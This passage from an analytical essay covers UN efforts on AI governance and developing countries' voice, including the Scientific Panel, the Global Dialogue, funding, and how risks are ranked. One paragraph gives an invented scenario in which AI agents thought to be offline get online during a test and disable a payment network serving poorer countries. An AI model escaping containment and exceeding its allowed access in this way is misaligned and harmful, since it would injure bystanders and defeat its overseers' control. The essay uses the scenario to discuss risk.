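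Robert Muggah, co-founder of the Igarapé Institute, had given a broader list that morning. Some risks were already present, such as cyberattacks, polluted information and heavy energy use. Others were on the horizon, and among these he named artificial general intelligence "outside of human control", which he called "a real concern". He then turned to the global South, for which an international task force had identified four main risks:

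- job losses and inequality;
- bias and discrimination;
- surveillance and loss of privacy;
- the concentration of power in a few AI companies.

The four risks do not include loss of control or a simple lack of access. Muggah thought job losses probably mattered most and said that 56 per cent of jobs in the global South were at high risk of displacement. In one recent sample cited in UNDP's article, only 4.7 per cent of women's jobs and 2.4 per cent of men's were in the most exposed categories. The two estimates must measure different things, and anyone who ranks job losses first ought to say which one they mean.

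### The case for putting loss of control first

In his main statements on AI, Steiner does not discuss loss of control, unless he meant that when he mentioned "control" in January 2026. This does not mean he denies the risk, since he was speaking as the head of a development agency, usually at events about development. Schellekens went further at the launch of UNDP's report, placing its work between the view of AI as an existential risk and the view that AI will solve humanity's problems. But his colleagues studied inequality, so we cannot judge from their findings whether the fear of existential risk is justified.

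The main reference for that fear is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. Singer and Munga (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. More than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to CEPIS's *International AI Safety Report Released, Warning of Growing Global Governance Gaps*. They warned of deepfakes, large-scale disinformation and too little oversight of increasingly autonomous systems.

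People who put such dangers first usually argue that the harm could be widespread and permanent. A country that adopts AI late can catch up, though it loses something by waiting. If AI systems escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic, recovery might be impossible. The harm would also cross borders and could reach countries that had never built an advanced model or profited from one. A pandemic, for example, could infect people in a village that has no electricity and gets no benefit from AI.

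A smaller failure could spread in the same way. Suppose a company in a rich country is testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and believes it has cut them off from the internet. The agents get online and, while pursuing their task, disable a payment network used by banks in a dozen poorer countries. People there cannot reach their money because of a test that their governments had no power to inspect or forbid. This invented case illustrates who would bear the harm, not how likely it is.

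Experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. In the Safety Report's first edition, from 2025, some considered loss of control implausible and others likely, according to Computer Weekly. A third group thought the likelihood modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention anyway. The two rankings of risk differ most over this third view, because exclusion is already happening and its harm is mostly reversible, while loss of control is uncertain and might be permanent. Without some agreement on how likely loss of control is, nobody can say which expected harm is larger.

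The two dangers may also be connected. ITU describes an "accumulative" theory of AI catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions wear down societies until they collapse. Mass unemployment in countries that cannot pay for retraining could be one of those disruptions. The UN's new Scientific Panel raised both dangers in July 2026 without ranking them. The UN (2026) reported the panel's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do, and The Next Web (2026) reported its concern that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on.

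Developing countries have a good reply to those who rank loss of control first. If a failure in California could harm people in Malawi, Malawi has a stronger claim to a say in how companies test and release AI. That claim does not depend on whether Malawi has gained anything from AI, and cheaper models would not satisfy it. Arguments that loss of control is the main risk therefore strengthen the demand for a part in decisions, even though they weaken the idea that missing out on benefits is the main danger.

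That does not settle whether wider participation would make AI safer. A government will struggle to participate effectively if it has no one who can examine a model, which is one reason skills and compute matter even to someone who cares only about safety. All 193 UN member states may also agree on less than a small group would. During its negotiation, the Global Digital Compact gained stronger language on representation but lost some of its language on safety.

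## Have developing countries gained a voice since 2024?

Developing countries take part in more UN discussions of AI than they did in 2024 and have some influence over what those discussions cover. They have gained almost no power over the decisions of AI companies and the leading AI states. They also have not received the money that would help them use their new seats.

Having a "voice" can mean at least four things, and a country may have one without the others:

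- being present when others discuss AI;
- helping to set the agenda;
- having a vote or a veto over the result;
- having the staff and knowledge to use the seat, such as an official who can judge whether a company tested its model in the country's own languages.

The main places to look for a voice for developing countries are the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly created both with one resolution in August 2025, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* (2025).

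### Who is in the room

The Panel's 40 experts assess existing research on AI and serve for three years. According to the UN, ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Guterres then recommended 40 for the General Assembly to appoint. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists each expert's country. The breakdown below groups the experts by UN region.

| UN regional group | Member states | Panel members |
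|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Africa | 54 | 8 |

Africa, Asia and Latin America together have 22 of the 40 members, although a few of those come from rich countries such as Japan and Singapore. The Western group has about one expert for every two countries, while Africa has one for every seven.

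Rich countries have a larger share of the experts when members are counted by where they live. In *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) found that over half were based in Europe and North America, nine of them in the United States. Only three of the eight Africans were based in Africa, and one of them, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Kherroubi Garcia points out that experts who move abroad still know their home countries. But all the members serve in a personal capacity, so a Senegalese professor at Princeton does not represent Senegal.

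Governments represent themselves at the Global Dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the event. That was 30 fewer than the UN's full membership. The co-chair from El Salvador said many states had been eager "to finally have a say", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

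Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This is probably not literally true, because every UN member could take part in negotiating the Compact's section on AI. But the number is close to the 118 countries that the Advisory Body had found to be outside the main AI initiatives, and the Geneva meeting, which was devoted to AI, included many such countries.

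Some participants from developing countries needed help to attend the meeting. The United Nations names the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry as contributors to their support. Such contributions are voluntary, so it is uncertain how many people they will help attend the next meeting.

### Who sets the agenda

The agenda reflects developing countries' concerns fairly well. The August 2025 resolution gave the Dialogue seven themes, including capacity-building, and the organisers devoted one of the four thematic discussions in Geneva to AI divides. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes their appointment as an effort to "shift the centre of gravity" away from the Western nations that usually dominate such forums. Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the next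 session with South Korea, in New York in May 2027.

The Panel has also taken up developing countries' concerns. When the General Assembly appointed its members, China asked them to make capacity-building a "core issue". The Panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covered seven areas, from AI science to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In November it published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity without a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). They can use existing systems, adapt open models or build narrower tools for particular tasks, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports. The Panel found that data receives the least investment, although countries can reuse good data more than anything else they might pay for.

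The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue what it wanted. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the global South, much as Steiner had treated it. But it also demands "an equal voice" in shaping AI policies and standards, which Steiner had not asked for in his main statements. It made seven demands:

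1. Treat training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how others use their national data and share in the benefits.
2. Expand financing for AI infrastructure, including through a global fund.
3. Strengthen capacity-building partnerships, including those among developing countries.
4. Make knowledge sharing and technology transfer mandatory, and combine them with training.
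5. Promote open-source AI that countries can adapt to their own languages and needs.
6. Make national rules compatible without making them identical.
7. Enable developing countries to take a substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and methods of evaluation.

The Dialogue's main written result was a summary in which the two co-chairs accept part of this. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence". They include the point that countries need capacity as well as access, and that gaps in compute, data and skills affect which countries can govern AI. None of the four mentions sovereignty over training data or the global fund. The South Centre wanted mandatory technology transfer, but the co-chairs wrote only of "access to relevant technologies and resources".

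### Does hosting bring influence?

A government can also influence the agenda by hosting a meeting. In February 2026, India held the AI Impact Summit, the first of the global AI summits to be held in the global South. Guterres said there that AI's future could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). He spoke directly after Sundar Pichai of Google and called for a $3 billion fund for developing countries.

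That request reached a prominent audience at the summit, but nine months later the fund was still only a proposal. Barbados had a similar experience when it co-hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries basic compute through shared regional pools of graphics chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also called for more investment in the global South, but the call did not commit anyone to provide money.

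Hosting a summit therefore seems to help a country draw attention to a problem more than solve it. India is also a poor guide to what a small country could achieve, because its market is large enough that AI companies would court it anyway.

### Votes and vetoes

Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority. When the Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay voted with it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the Russian expert. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with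 Russia, China and many developing countries. The other 72 member states did not record a vote.

Developing countries and their partners can appoint a UN expert body over American opposition, but they have much less control over what it does. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. The global North, he says, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

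The UN's climate panel gives governments more power than the AI panel does, because they review its draft reports and approve the summaries for policymakers. Similar rules for AI would have let a developing country object to a sentence it thought unfair, but the United States and China could have done the same. The process would also have been slow. The climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each assessment, while the AI panel has to report every year.

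The states agreed that the Panel should be independent of technology companies, but Oweke doubts this is achievable because four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology firms.

The Dialogue has no votes or vetoes because, in the United Nations' words, it "is not a negotiating forum", and its outcomes are not binding. The UN says that this allows countries to take part on an equal footing, and it does spare small delegations long arguments over wording. But it also deprives them of some bargaining power. In a negotiation that requires consensus, even a very small state can refuse to agree until others meet one of its demands.

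### The case against a UN role

The United States' representative called even the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

Neither body can regulate anything, so that part of the objection is weak. The point about competition is stronger, because a government that expects AI to determine its place in the world has little reason to let 192 others influence how it uses the technology.

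According to *Mind the AI gap* (Cserep, 2026), Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation argued at the India summit that the UN must lead because it is the only platform open to all governments. Guterres made the same argument in Bridgetown, saying that universal membership gives the UN the legitimacy to lead. Neither is a neutral judge, since the UN Foundation exists to support the UN, but no other forum offers every government a seat.

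This is a good answer to who should be heard, but it does not show that a powerful state would follow the UN's advice. The American position has also been less absolute than the vote suggests. The Assembly adopted the August 2025 resolution by consensus, and the United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

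### Decisions outside the UN

AI companies decide which models to train and when to release them, and no developing country has a vote in those decisions. Guterres said in Bridgetown that power was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", and that the UN was not adequately equipped for the change.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, suggested at the same summit that small states could set terms as customers. An interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes and added that this should be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica. She also thought an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

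A company that rejected the condition would lose little by leaving a market as small as Barbados, so the condition would be much more credible if many countries imposed it together. President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly proposed that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to larger markets.

That call, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed, is itself an initiative outside the UN. Norway and Finland issued another call, for the control of frontier models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November, according to Global Issues. Most UN members have not signed either call.

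The United States and China also held talks on AI in September and November 2026. Other countries were not included, although any agreement or failure to agree would affect them. Their exclusion matters most for military AI. Guterres said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. Yet the Compact covers only non-military uses, and the organisers of the Bridgetown summit also left military AI off the agenda.

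### Staff, knowledge and money

Many governments would struggle to use a stronger vote. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to cyberattacks and similar incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited before the Bridgetown summit. He said many countries also cannot test AI models developed elsewhere.

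Guterres wants his $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable compute. He told the India summit that this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year. The $3 billion is at least three times what the Advisory Body proposed for one year, but Guterres did not say how many years the money should cover.

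In July, Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would "soon put forward recommendations" for the fund (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*). The fund still did not exist in November, so governments could not pay into it, and the UN's reports of his speeches in those months mention no pledges. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to raise the money.

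A cheaper project, a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, has advanced further. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training and research centres for it. The nominations are a sign of interest, but they do not show how many officials the centres will train or how well.

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development is another attempt to provide practical help. Italy designed it with UNDP during its 2024 presidency of the G7, and an Italian deputy minister, Valentino Valentini, presented it at the September 2024 event where Steiner spoke, according to Digital Watch. The Hub could help developing countries with capacity, but it is weak evidence that they have gained influence over the agenda, because it came out of the G7, which has no developing countries as members.

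Some Pacific countries are already benefiting from AI. Karim (2026) reports in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* that AI fisheries monitoring has helped Kiribati's government recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. Kanni Wignaraja, UNDP's regional director for Asia and the Pacific, called such results "wins within a system the Pacific did not design". She urged the region to act while governments were still writing the rules.

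### How much of this is Steiner's work?

The Hub is the clearest link between Steiner and these developments. UNDP helped design it while he was Administrator and opened it in June 2025, the month he left. It is part of his record as head of the agency, but that does not show that the idea was his.

There is no evidence that Steiner shaped the Panel or the Dialogue. The Advisory Body had recommended both, and the General Assembly created them about two months after he left UNDP. UNDP was not one of the three UN bodies that reviewed candidates for the Panel. It is also not part of the Dialogue's secretariat, which ITU, UNESCO, the UN's digital office and the Secretary-General's office run together. However, the United Nations lists UNDP's work among the many existing efforts that the Dialogue builds on.
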